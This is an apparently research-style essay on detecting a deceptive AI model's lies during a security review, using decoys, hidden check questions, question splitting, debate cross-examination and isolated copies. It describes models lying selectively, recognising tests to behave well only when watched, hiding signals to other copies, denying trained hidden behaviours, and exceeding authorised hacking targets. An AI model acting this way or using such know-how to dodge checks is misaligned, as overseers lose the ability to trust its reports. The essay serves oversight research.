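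In the Burj Khalifa example, only the first step mentions the building. Many questions can't be split so that their subject disappears after one step. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient can safely take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with fluconazole, which treats fungal infections. The combination is often unsafe because fluconazole slows the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and the resulting build-up of warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

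The doctor could ask one session which enzymes break down warfarin and another which enzymes fluconazole blocks. CYP2C9 appears in both answers, which reveals the danger. Splitting the question this way hides the combination from both sessions. A model whose only goal was to lie about taking the two drugs together would have to give false answers to everyone who asked which enzymes fluconazole blocks. But a model with the broader goal of making fluconazole look safer could still leave CYP2C9 out of the second answer, because that question names the drug.

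The doctor could ask which drugs block CYP2C9 without naming either drug, but this doesn't help much. The answer has to name fluconazole, and the model can leave it off the list. The doctor would also have to know which enzyme to ask about. Requesting a list for every enzyme would be like downloading a whole database to hide which entry you want. And if the only evidence about two drugs comes from patients who took both, no smaller question will get the answer.

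The difficulty is that the answer depends on which drugs they are. When an answer depends only on the structure of a problem, the querier can change the subject completely. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a health authority that has to divide scarce supplies among hospitals. A small local model rewrites this as a question about finding the cheapest route through a network and sends it to a stronger model in the cloud.

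In a small version of the problem, two hospitals each need two units of a medicine, but only three are available. Each missing unit carries a penalty of 3 points at hospital A, where the need is more urgent, and 1 point at hospital B. In the network, each stop stands for the number of units handed out so far, and each link carries the penalty for the shortage it would cause. Going from 0 to 2 gives hospital A everything it needs, with no penalty. Going on from 2 to 3 gives hospital B one unit, with a penalty of 1. The total penalty for this route is 1, compared with 3 for giving A one unit and B two. The cloud model finds the route with the lowest total penalty without being told about hospitals or medicine, and the local model translates the route back into deliveries.

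The researchers tested this on 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budgets and programming problems. When they removed only names, numbers and other sensitive values, the cloud model's first guess about the subject or the type of task was right 93% to 99% of the time. After the full rewriting, its first guess was never right, and the local models still solved every task with its help. The rewritten tasks could still leak information. If hospital problems always became network problems, for example, a model that learned the pattern could translate them back. The experiment also assumes that the cloud model may try to work out the original task but follows instructions, so it doesn't test what a lying model would do.

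According to the paper, the method works poorly for questions about the effects or use of a particular medication, because the answers depend on the medication itself. For those questions, the researchers suggest using a local knowledge base instead of the cloud model.

### When a split hides something

Splitting a question hides its purpose best when many people ask each part for other reasons, each part goes to a separate session, and no single part contains the disputed fact. The company that wants to vet Northgate's payment connector will find the last condition the hardest to meet.

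Suppose the connector checks a digital signature on every payment unless a setting called "mode" equals 7. Elsewhere in the code, any message that begins with a certain string of characters sets mode to 7. The company could ask one session when the signature check is skipped, a second what can change the setting, and a third who can send such messages. Plenty of harmless software skips checks in a test mode, so the first session has no clear sign of a backdoor. The company discovers the backdoor only when it puts the three answers together.

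If Northgate had instead hidden the backdoor in one function, a single session would receive the whole backdoor and could call it harmless. The company can't tell in advance which kind of backdoor the code contains, if any. With either kind, a model that already knows Northgate's code may recognise a piece of it.

The company can at least test how much a split reveals. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that an observer learns a fact only if what it sees changes with that fact. They create two versions of a task that differ only in a private detail, then measure how well an observer can tell which version an agent is working on. The company could similarly split its question about Northgate and the same question about another supplier, then ask a model it trusts to match each sub-question to the right supplier.

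This test can catch leaks that a simple search for names would miss. He and colleagues gave a shopping agent private facts about its user that it didn't need for the task. An observer who saw only what the merchant saw could pick the right version about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In conversations where an AI judge had found no disclosure, the observer was still right about 61% to 65% of the time, because the agent had used vague descriptions. For example, after a user described a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the shop that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

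Small leaks also add up if an observer can link several runs. He and colleagues prove that after n independent sessions, the observer's advantage is at most

√(2n) · h,

where the advantage is 0 for guessing at random and 1 for always being right, and h (the Hellinger distance) measures how much one session's view differs between the two versions. If h is 0.01, the limit is about 0.014 after one session and 0.14 after 100. The parts of a single chain aren't independent, because each uses the answer to the one before, so this formula applies to repeated runs of the whole chain.

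Training against this test reduced one observer's advantage from 0.81 to 0.03, and the shopping agent completed more of its tasks than before. But the agent was hiding facts that the task didn't require. He and colleagues also prove that if a task requires the other side to receive some information, no agent can complete it without revealing whatever that information gives away. For example, a user can't learn in a session which enzymes fluconazole blocks unless the question or the answer names fluconazole.

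Whoever does the splitting sees the target question, so the company has to trust that person or model. If the suspect model did the splitting, it could leave out the question about what changes the setting. Every session could then answer truthfully, and the company would still conclude that the connector was safe. The model could also put an unusual phrase in each part as a signal to its other copies. A session's reply could carry a signal too, so the splitter should copy only the bare fact, such as "Chicago", into the next session's prompt.

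Both *Ask Without Telling* and *PrivMeSA* assume that the local model is trustworthy. *Ask Without Telling* gives some evidence that this model can be the weaker one, because its local models couldn't reliably solve the 100 tasks alone but could disguise them and use the help they got. But those tasks had a clear structure. To split the Northgate question well, a trusted model would have to take into account that a signature check can depend on a setting that changes elsewhere in the code. A model that could do that could already do much of the security review itself.

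## Do decoys and hidden check questions help?

Splitting a question well takes skill. It is much easier to send the whole question along with decoys, which are extra questions sent only to hide which one the asker cares about. Privacy tools have used decoys for two decades.

### Hiding a search among random searches

In 2006 AOL published the search queries of about 650,000 users, and reporters identified at least one of them from her searches alone. TrackMeNot, a free browser extension released the same year, tries to hide a user's searches among automatic queries that it sends to search engines, ten an hour by default. It picks these queries at random from a list of 100 to 200 phrases taken from news feeds and popular searches, and gradually replaces the listed phrases with others from the results pages. To look more human, it also clicks on some results and sometimes sends several related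 queries in quick succession. Its developers admitted in *TrackMeNot* (2011) that the first versions were fairly simple and gave no strong guarantee of privacy.

A search engine that remembers a user's earlier searches can pick out many of the real ones from among decoys. In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena combined the real queries of 60 AOL users with decoys from a browser extension. They trained standard classifiers on two months of each user's searches to separate that user's third month of searches from the decoys. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real queries and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. The share of real queries identified ranged from under 10% for some users to 100% for others.

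An attacker can identify some real queries without the user's history. In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) grouped queries by meaning and guessed that the largest group came from the user, since people search for related things while TrackMeNot's decoys jump between topics. In logs of 79 and 131 queries, every query in the largest group was real, although these groups held only 15% and 25% of the user's queries. The method failed on a log of 600 queries because there were enough decoys to form groups of their own. Houssiau writes in *Web Privacy* that a review of such tools concluded that none of those it evaluated prevented an attacker from extracting sensitive information.

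### Decoys for chatbots

Random searches are easy to spot partly because they don't resemble the user's own. *ConfusionPrompt* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by making each decoy from the real prompt. A small model on the user's computer replaces the private details, turning a question about the responsibilities of software engineers into one about those of schoolteachers. The computer then sends the real prompt and the decoys to the online model and keeps only the reply to the real one.

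The number of decoys needed grows quickly with the number of private details. Suppose a prompt contains three private details, and the user wants an attacker to have at most a one-in-ten chance of guessing any of them, even after learning the other two. The batch then needs 1,000 prompts to cover every combination of ten options for each detail. If the user can split the prompt into three sub-questions with one detail each, 30 prompts are enough.

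Mai and colleagues trained two classifiers to find the real prompt in a batch. When the decoys were fluent, the classifiers did about as well as random guessing. The method reduced accuracy somewhat, mostly because it splits the question and recombines the answers. With GPT-4o as the online model, accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions fell from 79% to 73%. Adding more decoys doesn't make the answers worse because, as Mai and colleagues point out, the server always receives the true queries.

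Yang and Iqbal (2026), in *PromptPET*, put the decoy inside the prompt itself. In their example, a 35-year-old recently diagnosed with depression asks for a therapist in Mountain View. A local model finds the sensitive details and chooses whether to delete each one, make it vaguer, replace it or add a decoy beside it. If it adds a decoy, the prompt might also ask for a dentist. The chatbot answers the two requests separately, and a simple program removes the answer about the dentist before the user sees the reply. This filtering recovered the right part of the reply 97.6% of the time.

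They tested each method on 2,182 real chatbot prompts. The privacy score measures how far the profile that an advertiser could infer changes, and the usefulness score measures how much of the original answer survives. Both run from 0 to 1:

| Treatment of sensitive details | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Delete | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Replace | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Make vaguer | 0.70 | 0.65 |
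| Add a decoy | 0.77 | 0.76 |

When the system could choose a treatment for each detail, it added a decoy 85% of the time. The profiler could still recover most of the user's profile from 17.5% of the prompts without a large loss of usefulness. Yang and Iqbal consider only single prompts, so their results don't show how well decoys would protect users from a provider that compares many prompts from the same account.

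### Why a decoy doesn't stop a lie

Yang and Iqbal assume an "honest but curious" provider, which answers correctly but tries to build a profile of the user. Decoy tools succeed against it if it can't tell, for example, whether the user wants a therapist or a dentist. A provider that lies selectively may not need to know which request is real.

Suppose the company asks whether Northgate's payment connector is safe and asks the same about 19 other suppliers' connectors. A model with a policy of calling Northgate's products safe will still call this one safe, because it judges each query alone. The company then keeps the false answer and discards the other 19. Decoys also don't reduce the leakage λ, because the target question is always in the batch. The decoys that Jeong and colleagues mixed into research agents' web traffic were likewise meant only to confuse an observer.

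Decoys can help against a model that chooses its lies by working out what the asker will do. Suppose the model would lie about whichever supplier the company is about to connect, but all 20 look equally likely. If it lies about only one, it has a 5% chance of picking that supplier. To be sure of misleading the company, it has to lie about all 20. The extra lies carry no risk for the model unless somebody can recognise some of them.

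### How often would a check catch a lie?

A check question is one whose answer the asker can verify, mixed in among others to catch false answers. If the company's engineers have already examined a few of the 20 connectors thoroughly, the company can use the questions about those as checks.

Suppose 5% of the questions a model lies on are checks. Each lie then has a 95% chance of escaping, and the chance of catching at least one of 60 lies is

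1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Now suppose the model recognises 80% of the checks and answers those honestly. Out of every 100 questions it would like to lie on, five are checks. It spots four of them, so it lies on the other 96, which include only one check. The chance of catching at least one of 60 lies falls to

1 − (95/96)⁶⁰ ≈ 47%.

If checks make up a share s of the questions the model would otherwise lie on, and it recognises a fraction r of the checks, each lie has a chance s(1 − r)/(1 − sr) of landing on a check. The table's two middle columns use s = 5%. The last column shows how many checks per real question the company would need for a 95% chance of catching a single lie.

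| Checks recognised | Chance of catching at least one of 60 lies | Chance of catching a single lie | Checks needed per real question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| 50% | 79% | 2.6% | 38 |
| 80% | 47% | 1.0% | 95 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.3% | 380 |

Checks therefore work much better against a model that lies often than against one that lies once. A company that uses a model for thousands of security reviews a year can hope to catch it if it lies often. If the model lies only about Northgate, the company will probably connect the backdoor before any check fails. A failed check also gives the company reason to stop trusting the model, but doesn't reveal the right answer to the target question.

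The 5% refers to the questions the model lies on, which may be very different from the questions the company asks. If one question in 20 is a check, but all the checks are about arithmetic or other suppliers, a model that lies only about Northgate will pass every one. To make a useful check, the company could put its own backdoor into a copy of Northgate's connector and ask whether that copy is safe, knowing that the right answer is no. But a model familiar with Northgate's code might notice the change and suspect a test.

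Honest mistakes also make lies harder to detect. If the model gets 1% of checks wrong by accident, the company should expect about ten failures in 1,000 checks, give or take three. Three more failures caused by lies wouldn't stand out. The company can treat a single failure as proof of dishonesty only if an honest model would almost never get that check wrong, and checks that easy may not look like the company's real questions.

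### Can models tell a test from real use?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

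Li and colleagues updated this experiment with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They put together 20 questions for eliciting a model's judgement, including four from Needham and colleagues, and chose up to five for each model because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Some asked directly whether the conversation was a test. Others asked whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world, or whether the person asking seemed to already know what a good answer would look like. The answers to these questions would also help a model decide when to lie.

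The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Some of the skill may have come from irrelevant clues. For instance, all the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more realistic, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores.

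We can use these scores to estimate how often checks would catch a lie if we assume that the model's ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of the same width. At an AUROC of 0.89, a model that treats 10% of real questions as tests can recognise about 67% of the checks. If 5% of the questions are checks, the chance of catching at least one of 60 lies is then about 68%. A more cautious model could stay honest whenever it was even slightly suspicious. If it treated half of all real questions as tests, it would recognise 96% of the checks, and the chance of catching it would fall to 23%. But it would also give up half of its opportunities to lie, possibly including the one about Northgate.

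A well-designed check might be harder to spot than the tests in these studies, many of which are well-known benchmarks with a distinctive format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested this on 37 smaller open models. On chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues, 24 of the models beat chance at telling tests from real requests, and the best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. The researchers then varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had scored above 0.64 dropped to about chance because they had mostly been recognising the format. A company can at least remove that clue by writing its checks the way its staff write real questions.

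Li and colleagues treat what a model reports when asked directly as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. But this assumes the model answers honestly. A model that planned to behave well only in tests would have a good reason to pretend it couldn't recognise them, and Li and colleagues say nobody has tested whether models do this.

### Models that notice without mentioning it

Instead of asking a model, researchers can search its written reasoning for comments about being tested, but these are rare in many models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that they appeared in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition for 11 of 15 models.

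A low rate of unprompted comments about being tested can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by UK AISI of two successive Claude models. When asked after a conversation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of conversations in which the model raised the possibility of a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only these comments would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

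The count can also rise for unrelated reasons. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

Researchers can look inside the model instead. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found a pattern in each one's internal activations that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to questions from an honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The strength of the internal pattern was also a very poor predictor of which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

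To find out whether such methods can detect silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model whose recognition they could observe. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep this out of its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, 14.8% of answers to real chatbot messages, and only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, which is also a test. The model readily recognized questions that looked like an exam but missed most tests that looked like chatbot misuse.

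They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared, using ten linear probes and two other kinds of method. None predicted it reliably. For now, a company that hides checks among its questions can't reliably tell which checks the model has recognised.

### Does recognising a test change the answers?

A model could recognise every check and still answer it as it would a real question. Evidence on whether recognising a check changes a model's answers is mixed, and most of it concerns harmful requests.

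In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) chose 55 harmful requests that often made Qwen3-32B mention a test, and gave it each request 500 times. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety. Some of this gap could reflect differences between the requests, so they also inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had contained none. Refusal rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between a sentence about testing whether the model could follow complex instructions and one about testing its ability to refuse. Refusals can therefore depend as much on what the model thinks the test is for as on whether it suspects one.

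Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested can also reveal worse behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. When researchers altered the model's activations to make it less likely to mention a test, it misbehaved more often in some of the honeypots.

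Other studies found weaker effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a grader would assess their answers lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them the situation was real lowered it more, to 12.2%. Across their experiments, how well a model recognised tests was only weakly related to most measures of how its behaviour changed.

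These experiments mostly measured whether a model refused or misbehaved, but a company relying on check questions needs to know whether a model that gives false answers in real use answers truthfully when it suspects a check. That is plausible, since models are more cautious in safety tests, but telling the truth on checks in order to lie elsewhere would take a more deliberate policy than caution does.

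Developers already have to work out what a perfect score means. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that recognised the test and held back would get the same score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be read alongside the card's findings on evaluation awareness.

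Outside testers have run into the same difficulty. Heidari and colleagues report that one tester declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. This appears to be Apollo Research's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, which gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) also describes.

### Traps that a server can't recognise

Quantum computing researchers have designed checks that are provably impossible to recognise. These checks build on schemes that let a client who prepares single quantum bits, or qubits, hide a computation from a quantum server. Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi published the best-known scheme in 2009. The client prepares each qubit at a secret angle, chosen from eight angles 45 degrees apart. The server links the qubits together, measures each one at an angle the client specifies, and reports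 each result as a 0 or a 1.

To disguise the instruction, the client adds the secret angle to the angle the computation needs, then adds either 0 or 180 degrees at random. For example, if the computation needs 90 degrees, the secret angle is 45 degrees, and the random addition is 180 degrees, the client tells the server to measure at 315 degrees. The client knows it added the extra 180 degrees, so it reverses the bit the server reports.

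Fitzsimons and Kashefi later added traps. A trap is a qubit surrounded by dummy qubits that keep it from linking to the rest, so the client can predict the result of measuring it. For example, if the client prepares a trap at 135 degrees and asks for a measurement at 315 degrees, the result has to be 1, so a server that reports 0 has made an error or lied.

In both examples, the server receives a qubit and an instruction to measure at 315 degrees. Examining the qubit doesn't reveal whether it is a trap. For any given instruction, the client is equally likely to have prepared the qubit at either of two opposite angles, and no measurement can tell one such 50-50 mix from another. So the server can't behave well only on the traps, whatever its computing power, which means that r is zero in the arithmetic of checks.

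Traps alone wouldn't be enough. If one qubit in 20 is a trap, a server that falsifies a single result still escapes detection 95% of the time. Fitzsimons and Kashefi therefore encode the computation in an error-correcting code, so that a few false results can't change the final answer. To change it, the server has to falsify many results, and any of them may come from a trap.

The company can't easily copy either step. It has no way to produce random questions that look exactly like its question about Northgate and whose answers it already knows. It also has no error-correcting code for a yes-or-no answer in English, so one lie is enough to mislead it.

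### Checks that workers learned to spot

Companies that pay large numbers of people online to label images or text have a problem more like the overseer's. They can't supervise everyone, so they mix in "gold" questions with known answers and remove workers who get too many wrong. An expert has to prepare each gold question, which is expensive, so companies keep reusing them.

This repetition lets workers identify the checks. Suppose 60 workers each label 45 ordinary images and 5 gold ones. Each of the 900 ordinary images goes to three workers, but there are only 20 gold images, so each of those appears 15 times. A single worker sees nothing unusual, but a group that compares notes can soon work out which images keep appearing, answer those carefully and guess the rest. Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed in 2018 how workers could automate this by using a browser plug-in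 to share what they saw.

Workers also get used to the attention checks in surveys, such as a long paragraph containing an instruction to ignore the question below it. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found in 2016 that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed these checks more often than university students did. The workers also did better on unfamiliar checks, so they weren't just remembering old ones. Experience may have taught them to look out for checks in general, or they may have read more carefully.

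An AI model can gain this kind of experience from its training data, which may include published benchmarks and papers about how researchers design tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that such knowledge can make a model score as safer even when it never mentions being tested. All copies of a model have whatever it learned in training, so they don't need a plug-in to share that information. If the company's doctored version of Northgate's connector gets into the developer's training data, every copy of the next model may recognise it. The company would then have to plant a different backdoor for each new round of checks.

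## What can an overseer hide when the question itself is visible?

Even if the company can't disguise its question about Northgate, it can control what else the model sees. It can leave out the earlier conversation, withhold the next question, and keep each copy of the model from seeing the other copies' answers. The model can still lie about Northgate, but it can't adjust the lie to suit what the company believes or is about to ask.

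### Questioning a debater that can't see the attack coming

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Proponents hope the honest model can narrow the argument to one small point that the judge can check. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2019 with people as debaters and found that dishonest debaters often escaped by using a word in two senses. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, for example, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air or only the ice.

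Prime numbers give a simpler example. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater claims there are five. It says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Its opponent can attack this in three ways:

1. If the opponent disputes the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5.
2. If the opponent disputes the second count, the debater lists 5 and 7.
3. If the opponent disputes the addition, the debater replies that the two ranges don't overlap, so it hasn't counted anything twice.

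Each reply is correct under some meaning of "between", but no single meaning makes all three correct. The debate follows only one line of attack, so the debater can wait for the attack and then choose a meaning that makes its reply correct.

Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination in 2020 to prevent this. Before attacking, the opponent questions a separate copy of the debater that has seen the argument only up to the two counts. It asks which ends of a range "between" includes. The copy doesn't know which attack is coming, and every possible answer exposes a flaw:

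| Ends included | Primes in the two ranges | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 3, 5 and 5, 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| Upper only | 2, 3, 5 and 7 | The second count should be one |
| Lower only | 2, 3 and 5, 7 | The first count should be two |
| Neither | 2, 3 and 7 | Both counts are too high |

The opponent attacks the flaw and shows the judge the copy's answer. If the debater then switches to another meaning, the judge can see the contradiction. A judge could spot this trick without help, but in a long technical argument, the judge might not have time to sort out every ambiguous term.

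The same trick could work for Northgate's connector, which skips the signature check for any message that begins with a certain string. The model might argue that only "internal" messages can skip the check and that outsiders can't send internal messages. The first claim is true if "internal" means beginning with the string, but the second is true only if it means coming from inside the company's network. A copy that has to define "internal" before anyone objects can't make both claims true.

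Cross-examination is easy to set up with language models. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the overseer can run several copies or, more cheaply, query one model with the earlier messages removed from its context. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. (The term has a second meaning. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), it refers to one debater pointing out a faulty step for the judge to check.)

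Training models to debate this way may be harder. A dishonest debater does best if its copies all agree with one another but its opponent can't predict what they will say. Barnes and Christiano suspected that this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

### Why separated liars contradict each other

Police use the same idea when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues modeled it mathematically in *Multi-prover interactive proofs* (1988). In their model, a verifier questions several provers it doesn't trust. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

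Suppose two provers make the impossible claim that Ann, Ben and Cal are sitting at two tables and that no two of them share a table. The verifier picks a name at random for each prover and asks where that person is sitting. The provers' answers should match if they get the same name and differ otherwise.

A single prover who heard both questions could pass every time, but separated provers can't. The first prover has three names and only two tables, so it must give the same table for two of the names, say Ann and Ben. When the second prover gets "Ann", its answer should match the first prover's table for Ann and differ from the first prover's table for Ben, but those are the same table. The same problem arises when it gets "Ben". At least two of the nine possible pairs of questions therefore expose the lie, so each round has at least a 22% chance of catching the provers. After 20 rounds,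 they have less than a 1% chance of avoiding detection.

Both provers know which false claim they are defending. The verifier hides from each prover only the question it asked the other, whereas in multi-oracle instance hiding, separating the oracles keeps the target itself secret.

Separating provers also lets a weak verifier check much harder claims. With one prover, it can check anything solvable with polynomial memory (PSPACE), while two or more separated provers let it check anything in NEXP, where the proof of a yes answer may be exponentially long. Cross-examination also extends what debate can check from PSPACE to NEXP.

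But the lie about the tables fails because no seating plan fits it. If the provers had claimed that Ann sat with Ben yesterday when she really sat with Cal, they could have agreed on a false plan and answered every question consistently. Separating the provers forces them to keep to one story, but the verifier catches a lie only if that story contradicts itself or something the verifier can check.

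*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relies on such a check. One debater writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. When each step has a definite answer, the human judgement needed stays constant however long the work is.

Isolated copies can also make random choices that neither debater can rig. In the paper's example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning estimates a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in one of them. To turn this into a decision, each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as at least one copy chose its number at random and neither saw the other's. If the opponent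 disputes the 75% estimate, human raters judge the study.

### Answering the parts without seeing the whole

Hiding context can also help when a model isn't planning to deceive anyone. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a hint about the expected answer can lead them to give a wrong answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether answering sub-questions in separate contexts reduces this effect.

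They gave a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 a total of 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. One question might ask whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model split this into questions about when each band formed, answered each one in a fresh context, and then used the two dates to answer the original question. In one test, the researchers added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer:

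| Method | Normal accuracy | Drop after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, after seeing examples | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| Reason step by step | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Answer sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Answer sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

The last two methods both split the question, but splitting it in a single context made the model more suggestible than ordinary reasoning did, so the protection seems to come from separating the contexts. Some of the remaining 9.2-point drop may come from the first and last steps, where the model still works with the original question.

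Separate contexts lowered normal accuracy by 4.2 points compared with step-by-step reasoning, partly because some sub-questions made no sense on their own. They also made the final answer depend more on each part. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time with separate contexts and 9.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues count this as an advantage because it suggests the model uses the reasoning it shows. But it also means one false sub-answer can more easily make the final answer wrong.

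Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with current models, but newer studies address parts of it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that past conversations or a stored profile of the user often made models more inclined to say what the user wanted to hear, although GPT-5.1 became less inclined to do so with simulated conversations. So for many models, starting a new session with memory turned off should remove some bias.

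Removing the tendency from the model itself may have worse side effects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) deleted a tiny set of weights that supported it. The models became much less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. An overseer who leaves out the user's opinion avoids this problem.

A fresh session may help less when a model reviews its own work. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the original session or in a new one that showed only the finished work. It scored 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. Song's earlier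 paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had reported a clear benefit, but its statistical test used only one of the three runs.

### A lie that every copy already knows

Isolation helps least against a model that decided on its lie in advance. All copies have the same weights, so if the model has a policy of calling Northgate's connector safe, the question alone triggers the lie in every copy. Cooney and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviours, and these models discuss those behaviours in their written reasoning but deny them when asked directly.

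The company could ask one copy whether the connector is safe and another whether it is dangerous. Copies that always say yes would contradict each other. But copies that always defend Northgate would say yes to the first question and no to the second, so their answers would be consistent.

Honest mistakes can be just as consistent. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its most likely reply and in 15 random samples. As models got larger, mistakes that varied between samples became much rarer, while consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. A standard detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying mistakes and 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance.

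Copies may even be able to coordinate on a lie they hadn't prepared. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players who can't communicate try to choose the same option. People often succeed by choosing whatever stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100 when picking a number up to 100. The models often did as well as people or better, but did worse when the obvious choice depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups.

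More reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. An overseer could exploit this by giving each copy the options in a different order.

Long, improvised lies are therefore the easiest to catch. Suppose two copies agree on each invented detail 90% of the time. If the details are independent, the copies will agree on all of 20 details only about 12% of the time. A single contradiction doesn't prove dishonesty, though, because honest copies that agree on each detail 98% of the time will still disagree on at least one of the 20 about a third of the time. A one-word lie such as "safe" contains no supporting details for the copies to contradict each other on.

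A different model may not repeat the lie, or at least may not make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B was consistently wrong. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer than Claude.

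Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is consistent with the 9.6%, which includes questions that the second model got right. Errors were also more correlated among more accurate models, so the protection may weaken as models improve.

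### What debate researchers haven't solved

Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to commit to an argument, but someone still has to find the flaw in it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. If both debaters are copies of a model biased toward getting Northgate's connector approved, the opponent might not search hard for the flaw.

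In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater presents an argument so long and complicated that neither side can find the mistake, even if an honest opponent is sure there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to address this problem. One model splits a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first model must then choose an estimate to dispute as too high or too low.

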